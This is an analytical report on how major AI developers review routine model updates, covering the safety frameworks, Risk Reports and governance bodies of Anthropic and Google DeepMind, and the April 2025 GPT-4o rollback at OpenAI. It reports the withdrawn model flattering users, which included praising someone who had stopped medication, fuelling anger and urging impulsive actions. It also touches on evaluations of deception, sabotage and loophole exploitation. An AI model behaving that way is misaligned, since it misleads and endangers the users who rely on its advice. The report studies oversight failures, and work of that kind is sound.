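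Between reports, Anthropic must publish an off-cycle analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic has not quantified "significantly". Because the comparison is with all such models, a cheap, small model could improve greatly without triggering this requirement, as long as it remained less capable than the flagship.

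For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the trigger is a significant increase in risk from misalignment or automated research, rather than an increase in capability. An internal model that became much more deceptive but no more capable might therefore require an analysis within 30 days. The same change in a public model would not meet the off-cycle test for public releases. The internal rule may still apply to some such changes before public release, because Anthropic usually deploys its frontier models to its own staff first.

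An update that falls within a Risk Report may still get very little space. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and it concentrates on the most capable. In the February report, the analysis of sabotage runs to about 45 pages, and roughly three of them cover models other than Opus 4.6. The corresponding part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August runs to almost 60 pages before its appendix. It concentrates on Mythos 5, a flagship model, and one that Anthropic calls only "Model 2", with about one page on other models.

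This is reasonable for dangerous abilities. If Anthropic's strongest model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, its weaker models presumably can't either. The same reasoning doesn't apply to behaviour, because a weak model can flatter people more than a strong one does. Anthropic seems to recognise this for some changes. The February report includes a separate alignment assessment of a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often than the standard one. Anthropic can evidently include a behavioural variant in a Risk Report when it thinks the change is relevant to catastrophic risk.

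### What the board and the trust see

Under version 2.2, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the Capability Report before a deployment went ahead, though the policy gave them no vote on it. Under version 3, they see a Risk Report only after it is approved, by which time many of the models it covers have been in public use for months.

Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the trust has also been entitled to regular briefings on Risk Reports and the training, tests and safeguards behind them. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, or of a single section, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. A trustee worried about small updates could ask for a review of those few pages on the other models, but the reviewer would still be judging the report's reasoning about catastrophic risk.

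### The warmer chatbot under both versions

Suppose Anthropic had made the warmer chatbot in autumn 2025 from a model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment two months earlier. The chatbot's effective compute would not have changed, and the calendar limit would still have been four months away. Under version 2.2, staff could have released it without testing it further or writing to the officer.

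If the last assessment had been seven months earlier, the same chatbot would have been overdue for a new one. The officer would have received a Capability Report on whether the chatbot could help build weapons or automate AI research. The report might have mentioned the new tone in passing. The officer could have used the discretionary power to order an assessment sooner, but that assessment would have tested for the same capabilities.

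If Anthropic released the warmer chatbot under version 3.4, just after a coverage date, there would be no off-cycle analysis because the chatbot isn't significantly more capable than existing models. The next Risk Report would cover it if people were still using it on that report's coverage date, probably as one of a group of similar models. The officer might not approve that report until long after the chatbot's release.

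The outcome could differ if the new training weakened the model's refusals. Anthropic has committed to keeping its practices in line with the protections described in a Risk Report, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Weaker refusals could matter more for a less capable model, because models under ASL-3 have separate classifiers that screen conversations whatever the chatbot's tone, while those under the lighter ASL-2 protections rely more on their own trained refusals, which retraining might disturb. However, ASL-2 models also have the least knowledge that could be dangerous.

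The tester could try an argument based on alignment, as at OpenAI. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include gathering evidence that models lack a propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users", and flattery is arguably a mild form of manipulation. But Anthropic wants this evidence to help show that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, and flattery about a restaurant is far from that kind of sabotage.

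Anthropic's policy also lacks a category for persuasion, as does OpenAI's. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but explained that it did not yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Version 3.4 sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for persuasion.

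### Other harms, handled elsewhere

Anthropic acknowledges these limits in the policy, writing that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and that its Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns. In the February Risk Report, it added the work of its alignment, safeguards and security teams to that list.

This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves the tester with no obvious place to raise the problem. The Usage Policy sets rules for customers, such as bans on using Claude to spread misinformation or commit fraud. The man with the savings has broken none of them, and the fault is the chatbot's. Research on societal impacts might eventually measure the problem, but it isn't a process for deciding whether to release an update. Anthropic also assesses its models' behaviour before release and lets staff report possible breaches of the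 Responsible Scaling Policy, though a bad tone alone wouldn't be a breach.

### Did version 3 weaken the review?

Critics of version 3.0 mostly focused on larger matters than routine updates. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company now makes some of its strongest commitments conditional on what competitors do, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

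For routine updates, the change removed a numerical trigger, a review tied to deployment and the officer's express power to order a full assessment. But it also requires published reports to cover every model still in public use on a coverage date. Under version 2.2, a minor model could be released, used and retired without any further assessment. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it promised more transparency and accountability, and it has largely delivered on transparency.

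The August report is the best evidence for this. Constantin reported that Anthropic used it to disclose that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for eleven months in its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million exchanges, and to downgrade a verdict from February. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of periodic reports, since Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. His approval assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst.

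The same episode shows the limits of scheduled reviews. The lapse must have begun before the February report came out, and Anthropic gave a more favourable verdict in that report than it could later defend. If a scheduled review can overlook the absence of classifiers, a central protection against a risk named in the policy, it is unlikely to detect that a chatbot has become slightly warmer.

Outsiders have so far checked only parts of these reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines one section of the August report for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

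In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators could find out which updates the Responsible Scaling Officer actually sees, provided they look beyond the most capable models.

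## Do Google DeepMind's councils review routine updates?

Google DeepMind's councils probably do not review most routine updates, although the company has the clearest written procedure of the three for checking whether an update has made a model more dangerous. After retraining a Gemini model, staff typically compare the new version with an earlier one. They do another full assessment only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the case for its safety. The safety framework does not require them to show the comparison to a council. A separate forum approves model releases, but Google does not appear to have said whether a change to a model's tone without a new version number counts as a release.

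### Who reviews what

The Responsibility and Safety Council has the broadest remit. According to Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams doing the most important work. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Google also lists it among the groups it worked with on robot safety. The council could presumably discuss a chatbot's personality, since its remit is wider than catastrophic risk, but Google DeepMind describes it as advising teams, not approving their releases.

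The Launch Review forum approves model releases, and other reviewers handle applications. Google says it evaluates "a wide array of risks" before launching either, so all these reviewers can consider much more than catastrophic harm. They are the most likely to see a warmer chatbot before its release.

The AGI Futures Council deals with much broader topics, including spreading the benefits of artificial general intelligence, priorities for technical safety, ambitious scientific projects and international standards. Nothing in Google's description suggests that it reviews individual updates.

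It is unclear whether the AGI Safety Council is still active. Google DeepMind's website described it as active in March 2026, but Google left it out of a February 2026 account of its governance forums, and the governance section of the current safety framework doesn't mention it either. Google does not appear to have announced closing it. The AGI Futures Council is not an obvious replacement, because it deals with opportunities as well as risks.

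Google DeepMind's leadership has since changed. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the company, according to Pichai and Hassabis' *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The team also studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relayed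 a *Wall Street Journal* report.

That last detail makes the move relevant to routine updates, since people who study such effects are well placed to notice when a new tone is bad for users. In 2024 Google had moved responsible AI teams in the other direction, into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. By the same reasoning, the 2026 move puts the responsibility team further from the models. It is unclear how the 2026 move affected the Responsibility and Safety Council.

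### The "appropriate governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, assigns its most important decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate because it already approves model releases. But the function also has to approve some risky uses of models inside Google, which are not launches in the ordinary sense, so the phrase may refer to different bodies for different decisions.

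The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems, but no names or job titles. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section thin and notes that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism seems fair. OpenAI and Anthropic also leave much to their own judgement, but they identify who exercises it.

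### How version 3.1 treats an updated model

Version 3.1 dates from April 17, 2026, and appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind was still using it for a release in September.

The framework has two kinds of capability threshold. A Critical Capability Level is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level, which version 3.1 introduced, is a lower level at which the harm could be significant but not severe. So far, the company has set tracked levels for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to warn staff that a model may soon reach one.

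The process for a model and its later versions works as follows:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff carry out a **critical capability assessment**. They test for specific dangerous abilities and give the model the tools and computing time that outsiders are likely to give it. They may skip this for a small private trial if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.
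2. After a later post-training run, staff typically carry out a **material capability change assessment**. They look at the new version's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general tests of ability. They may add short, automated versions of the dangerous-capability tests.
3. Staff repeat the full assessment if the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and they also believe that the increase could materially undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. An example is a version that might reach a critical level its predecessor had not.
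4. If a model has reached a tracked or critical level, staff add safeguards and assess the risk that remains. At a critical level they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The governance function must accept the remaining risk before an external release.

The material capability change assessment largely avoids the circularity in OpenAI's rule, which requires staff to test only the updates they already have reason to suspect. Google DeepMind usually does its check when a post-training run ends. The commitment is still fairly loose, because staff assess "various" checkpoints (saved versions of the model), not necessarily every version that reaches users, and the tests for dangerous abilities are optional at this stage. Without those tests, the assessment could miss an update that makes the model much better at one dangerous biological task but barely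 changes its general scores.

Staff compare the new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, not just with the version before it. If ten updates each raised a test score by one point, the tenth would show a gain of ten points. As long as someone runs the comparison, improvements can't add up unnoticed just because each one was small.

Version 3.1 also made the full assessment somewhat easier to avoid. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, called for another assessment when a model had new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1, staff must also believe that the increase could undermine the case for safety. This is sensible when a model has become better at, say, translating poetry, but it also allows staff to measure a large gain and decide that it doesn't matter, and the framework doesn't require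 them to consult anyone else. The company also judges when a new version of a model makes a "substantial modification", a term that has a legal meaning as well.

The governance function has to approve a general public release only when a model has reached a tracked or critical level. Below those levels, any approval comes from the ordinary launch review. If staff find that a model has reached no threshold, its risk counts as acceptable under the framework without further approval.

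### The warmer chatbot as a Gemini update

If Google DeepMind retrained a Gemini model to be warmer, the framework would treat the result as a new version of the same model, because its basic abilities would still come mainly from the same foundational training run. Staff would probably carry out a material capability change assessment, since the new tone required post-training. If Google only added a line to the system prompt, there would be no post-training run to trigger that assessment.

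Since the warmer version's capability scores are unchanged, staff would not need a full assessment or a decision from the governance function. The update would get more testing than OpenAI's framework requires, but none of it would cover what the chatbot tells a man about his brother-in-law's restaurant.

If the warmer tone also made the model refuse fewer dangerous requests, staff might have to notify the governance function, depending on whether the model was already at a critical level. A model at that level has a safety case, which may rely on its refusals, and staff must send material changes in that case to the governance function. This requirement would not apply to a model below every threshold, because it has no safety case. Weaker refusals would not trigger a full assessment either, since the trigger is an increase in ability.

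### Why the manipulation threshold would probably miss it

Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe harm to result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it "nascent".

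The threshold is designed to address misuse, which the framework defines in terms of threat actors who exploit a model's abilities. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described the threshold as a way to track capabilities that "could be misused" to change what people believe and do. Nobody is misusing the warmer chatbot, since the man asked it an ordinary question and the developer wanted it to be pleasant.

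Flattery also works differently from the persuasion that the threshold describes. The man already believes in the restaurant, and the chatbot agrees with him. A flattering model might even score low on a test of how far it can move people from their original opinions, because it leaves those opinions unchanged. Its flattery could still do harm by removing the last doubt that would have kept him from investing.

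Google DeepMind measures manipulation by studying conversations between models and people. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at changing beliefs than a baseline without AI, with a maximum odds ratio of 3.6. If 20% of people changed their minds in the baseline group, that ratio would mean about 47% did so after talking with the model. Gemini 3 Pro had the same maximum, and both models were below the alert threshold. This is a serious attempt to measure influence on people, and it found a considerable effect, but the company published the result as part of a full assessment, which the warmer chatbot would not receive.

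A model's willingness to influence people can also change without its ability changing. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, examined how often models try to persuade users on conspiracy theories and harmful subjects. It found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had become worse. An assessment that looks for increases in capability could easily miss such a change, and the warmer chatbot's fault is also a tendency rather than a capability.

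The tester might do better to present flattery as misalignment. The framework calls for periodic assessments once a model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that it might significantly undermine human control. These assessments may consider the model's "alignment propensities", or how it tends to behave, so a habit of telling users what they want to hear could be relevant evidence. But a model that merely flatters people may be far below that threshold, and the assessment would address the risk of losing control of the model rather than the risk to the man's savings.

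### Is "tone" in the model cards the same thing?

Google DeepMind publishes model cards, its equivalent of OpenAI's system cards, and the cards for several recent Gemini models include a score for tone. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card describes it as an automated measurement of the "objective tone" of the model's refusals. A higher score means a better tone on sensitive topics, according to a footnote. A chatbot that refused, without lecturing the user, to explain how to pick a lock would presumably score well. The score therefore has little to do with warmth.

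By September 2026, the company described the measurement as covering the model's responses, no longer only its refusals, though the footnote still referred to sensitive topics. It is unclear whether the test itself changed.

Google reported that its evaluations of Gemini 3 showed less sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The safety tables in the model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the later Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper, do not include a sycophancy score. Google may test every version without publishing the results, or it may test only major models.

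Red teaming could also turn up a qualitative concern. Specialists outside the model's development team attack each of these models by hand and pass their main findings back to the developers. For the recent Flash models, they also looked for problems beyond Google's strict policies and found "no egregious concerns". "Egregious" is a high bar, so a tester's report that the chatbot was slightly too encouraging would not obviously count.

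### Major and minor releases compared

The cards show how the framework has worked in practice, at least for models that received their own names.

| Release | Frontier safety assessment | Published material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Full | Report of more than 90 pages and a model card |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Full | Nine-page model card with results for five kinds of risk |
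| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Full | Model card with a table of results, and a separate report |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Comparison with 3.7 Flash | Model card with a paragraph on frontier safety |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | Comparison with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro | Model card with a short explanation |

Google DeepMind's ordinary updates get no report comparable to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation. That report also has chapters on outside testing, loss of control and alignment, including whether the model cheats or exploits loopholes in its instructions.

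Even a minor version update can get a full assessment, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash did. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the model had reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction, but not the critical levels.

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed three weeks later and was Google's third Flash release in six weeks, according to The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is the clearest public example of the shorter route. Staff found no meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains over 3.7 Flash in the framework's risk areas, and concluded that the new model was also unlikely to reach any threshold.

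That conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because the section on frontier safety gives no scores for the comparison. Elsewhere in the card, the company advertises improvements in software engineering, a skill closely related to hacking. The margin for error was also smaller than usual. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, staff can assume that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. Gemini 3.7 Flash had already passed two alert thresholds, so the company couldn't assume this about its successor in those areas and had to rely on the comparison.

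Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor on one ordinary safety test, which measured how well it followed safety policies in several languages. Google called this a slight regression. Staff checked the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious, and Google released the model. By contrast, the model had to meet "required launch thresholds" on child safety. A measured decline in a chatbot's behaviour therefore need not block a release, and an unmeasured one is presumably even less likely to.

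### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google has not always published its results on time. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, but without a model card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. An AI governance expert called the card that later appeared "meager", Fortune reported.

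The dispute lasted for months, and in August Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested the model. Google had released the model as a preview, and had said in May that a detailed technical report would follow with the final version. In its reply, the company better addressed whether anyone had tested the model than why the public had to wait for the results when people were already using it.

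During the dispute, a Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, a specialist in AI governance, warned that Google might then stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model.

Google DeepMind has mostly published a separate model card for each version with its own name. *Model cards*, an index on the company's website, has entries for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and for many audio and image models. But because the index is organised by named model, if Google retrained Gemini 3.8 Flash to be warmer and kept the name, the public record might contain no more than a revised card. Google DeepMind says it may update a card when it improves or revises a model, but it does not promise to do so each time.

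## How did the flattering GPT-4o update pass review in April 2025?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave most routine updates to their ordinary launch reviews. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch review passed a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had thought something was wrong, but OpenAI released the update because it had done well on the company's tests and the users who tried it early liked it.

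### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users began complaining almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collected more alarming reports. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Many of these examples come from users' screenshots, and some users may have coaxed the model into its worst answers. But OpenAI confirmed the general pattern, writing that besides flattering users, the model had validated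 doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, April 28. Fortune reported that Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would get it later that day. The flattering version had been in general use for about four days.

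### What OpenAI had changed

OpenAI wrote in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had wanted the chatbot's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Engineers had also been trying to improve the model's science and coding.

The best-known change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained the model on these clicks before, even though it had collected them for a couple of years. The data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people click it for answers that please them as well as ones that help them.

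OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that a candid answer earns 8 points from the primary signal and 4 from user approval, while a flattering answer earns 6 and 9. If one change gives user approval a weight of 20%, the candid answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6, and training favours candour. A second change equivalent to adding another 10% would also be harmless on its own, but at a combined 30% the flattering answer scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8. Staff who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

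Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. OpenAI initially thought that each change may have played a part. Employees later told journalists that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. These explanations could all be true, but OpenAI did not say how much each factor contributed.

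### How the update did on each check

The most detailed outside account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the journalists, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried these on some users. OpenAI eventually released the version known internally as HH.

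HH generally did well in offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists public datasets for testing it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model was already supposed to act as a firm sounding board for users' ideas and not "a sponge that doles out praise", but OpenAI had no test of whether a new version followed this rule. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

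**Safety evaluations.** HH evidently passed OpenAI's safety evaluations, since a bad result could have stopped the launch. But most of them were designed to catch malicious use, which doesn't include asking for an honest opinion of a business plan. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but it didn't explain why those tests revealed no problem with a model that later congratulated someone for stopping their medication. The tests may have consisted mainly of direct questions, which would show whether the model gives dangerous advice but not whether it applauds a dangerous decision the user has already made.

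**Frontier-risk tests and red teaming.** OpenAI did not disclose whether it used frontier-risk tests or red teaming on HH, which was not clearly the kind of release it reserved them for. The frontier-risk tests, which look for dangerous abilities, probably would not have caught the flattery. Red teamers might have noticed it if they had spent time posing as ordinary people in a bad state of mind.

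In the A/B test, OpenAI compared the candidates by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, by which of two answers they preferred, and by how they used the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. People come back to chatbots that flatter them as well as to useful ones, and OpenAI later admitted that the test lacked the signals to distinguish the two.

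The test was also a poor check on this update because it largely measured what OpenAI had just trained the model to produce. User approval was one of the rewards in training, then helped OpenAI choose HH from the remaining candidates, and finally counted as the evidence for launching it. Each of these steps would have favoured a version that had become good at winning approval without being any more helpful.

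**Expert spot checks.** The "vibe checks" were the only step for which OpenAI reported any doubts.

### Who objected, and who decided

According to OpenAI, some expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

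Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check, and one of its members told the reporters that the team had found HH off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

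These accounts are hard to reconcile completely. Perhaps the testers' formal reports mentioned only tone while the Slack channel discussed sycophancy by name, in which case OpenAI's statement is accurate but leaves out something important. The journalists relied partly on anonymous employees, who may have remembered their warnings as sharper than they were. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warnings as vague. The newspaper's version seems more likely on the main point, because several employees contributed to it and specialists in tone would probably have noticed a model that flattered people this much.

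OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, asked why a company would have expert testers if it didn't give their views more weight than those of general users.

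The decision had some merit given what OpenAI knew at the time. A few testers probably dislike something about most new versions, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. Their unease about HH was strong evidence if they had rarely felt that way before, but almost uninformative if they felt that way every time.

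OpenAI had options between launching the update and cancelling it. Staff could have measured the qualitative concern in a day by giving bad business plans to the old and new versions and counting how often each approved them. The company evidently thought such tests were feasible, because it was already developing some and later decided it needed to speed up that work.

It is still unclear who made the decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they do not say who gave final approval. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed the approval process and who was accountable for it among its open questions.

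Court cases may eventually show how the update passed review. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "has personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit", but the allegation is about his role in general and doesn't mention the April update.

In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation by several states that covers ChatGPT's sycophantic behaviour, according to Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Eight other states sued the company in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the eight suits should not count as eight independent investigations. Internal messages or sworn testimony from any of these cases would be much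 better evidence than the complaints.

### Was the Safety Advisory Group involved?

OpenAI describes the review step by step in its long account of the episode but does not mention the Safety Advisory Group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't mention the group either.

The simplest explanation is that the group played no part. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, ten days old when OpenAI finished the rollout, gave staff little reason to refer an update like this one to the group. Altman advertised a gain in intelligence, but OpenAI did not yet think even its best models posed severe risks. The company also wrote that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked, which suggests the two processes were largely separate.

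The Safety Advisory Group may still have seen HH. Someone might have asked it whether the framework applied, or sent it test results that showed no dangerous abilities, and OpenAI might have left this out as irrelevant. If the group did look at HH, it could have correctly found no severe risk without commenting on flattery. The episode is therefore good evidence that the launch review failed, but not that the group did its own job badly.

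### Did the quick rollback show that the system worked?

OpenAI did not defend the launch, but it argued that testing will never catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. One could reasonably defend the whole process on this basis. No laboratory test can reproduce the variety of questions that hundreds of millions of people ask, and OpenAI noticed the fault within two days of completing the rollout, reduced it the same night and removed it soon afterwards. If a company can reverse a mistake this quickly, long reviews of every small update may not be worth the delay.

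This defence is weak partly because OpenAI's own staff had noticed the problem before the launch, so the company did not need real-world use to discover it. The number of people involved also weakens the defence. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and if only one in a thousand asked about a serious decision during those four days, that would be 500,000 people. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on the answer. Georgetown Law also asked whether and how OpenAI had told users that their earlier conversations might have been affected.

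The most serious objection is that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and it presumably was more balanced than HH, the update OpenAI withdrew. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

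In March, before HH was released to the public, Altman and other leaders received many strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They do not tie these cases to particular versions or establish how many would have happened with a less flattering model. Still, the cases suggest that the problem extended beyond four days in April.

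Users were thus good at exposing flattery that was blatant enough to be funny, and they shared the soggy cereal answer because it was absurd. But someone who receives slightly too much encouragement every day for months may never complain, and may well click thumbs-up. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking.

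### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its list of changes on May 2, 2025. It also said that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

| Promise | What OpenAI left open |
|---|---|
| Explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch | Who gives the approval |
| Treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as launch-blocking | How bad a problem has to be |
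| Block launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good | Whose concerns count, and whether testers can appeal |
| Give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing | How much more |
| Let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase | Which updates |
| Improve offline evaluations, A/B tests and checks against the Model Spec | What the new tests must show |
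| Announce updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and explain known limitations | How small a change can be before it no longer counts as an update |

The third promise matters most for a tester with a qualitative concern. In April, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than testers' unease. Under the new rule, the company could no longer dismiss a concern merely because it wasn't quantified. But OpenAI did not give testers a veto. Someone still has to judge whether a feeling that the model is "off" is serious enough to stop a release, so the same managers could formally consider the same warning and still approve the update.

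OpenAI presented these promises as a change to its safety review process, but it did not propose sending such updates to the Safety Advisory Group or adding flattery to the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders had little way to check the promises. Almost three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

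The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A reviewer who wanted to stop a popular but flattering update that autumn would have been opposing a version that helped the company meet that goal.

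## Who checks a change to the system prompt?

In the publicly known cases, the people who build the product check changes to the system prompt, though sometimes nobody does. Editing the prompt doesn't require training the model, and the change reaches users almost immediately. This is useful in an emergency, as when OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt overnight in April 2025. But it also means one employee can change what a chatbot tells many people before anyone else has read the edit.

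### Why a prompt edit doesn't trigger a review

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly require reviews of new or more capable models, and Google DeepMind does an extra check after a post-training run. A prompt edit involves neither, so it normally doesn't trigger these reviews.

This is partly reasonable. A new line in the chatbot's prompt is unlikely to unlock a dangerous ability that good tests missed, because tests for dangerous abilities already account for a determined attacker, and businesses that connect their own software to a model already write their own system prompts.

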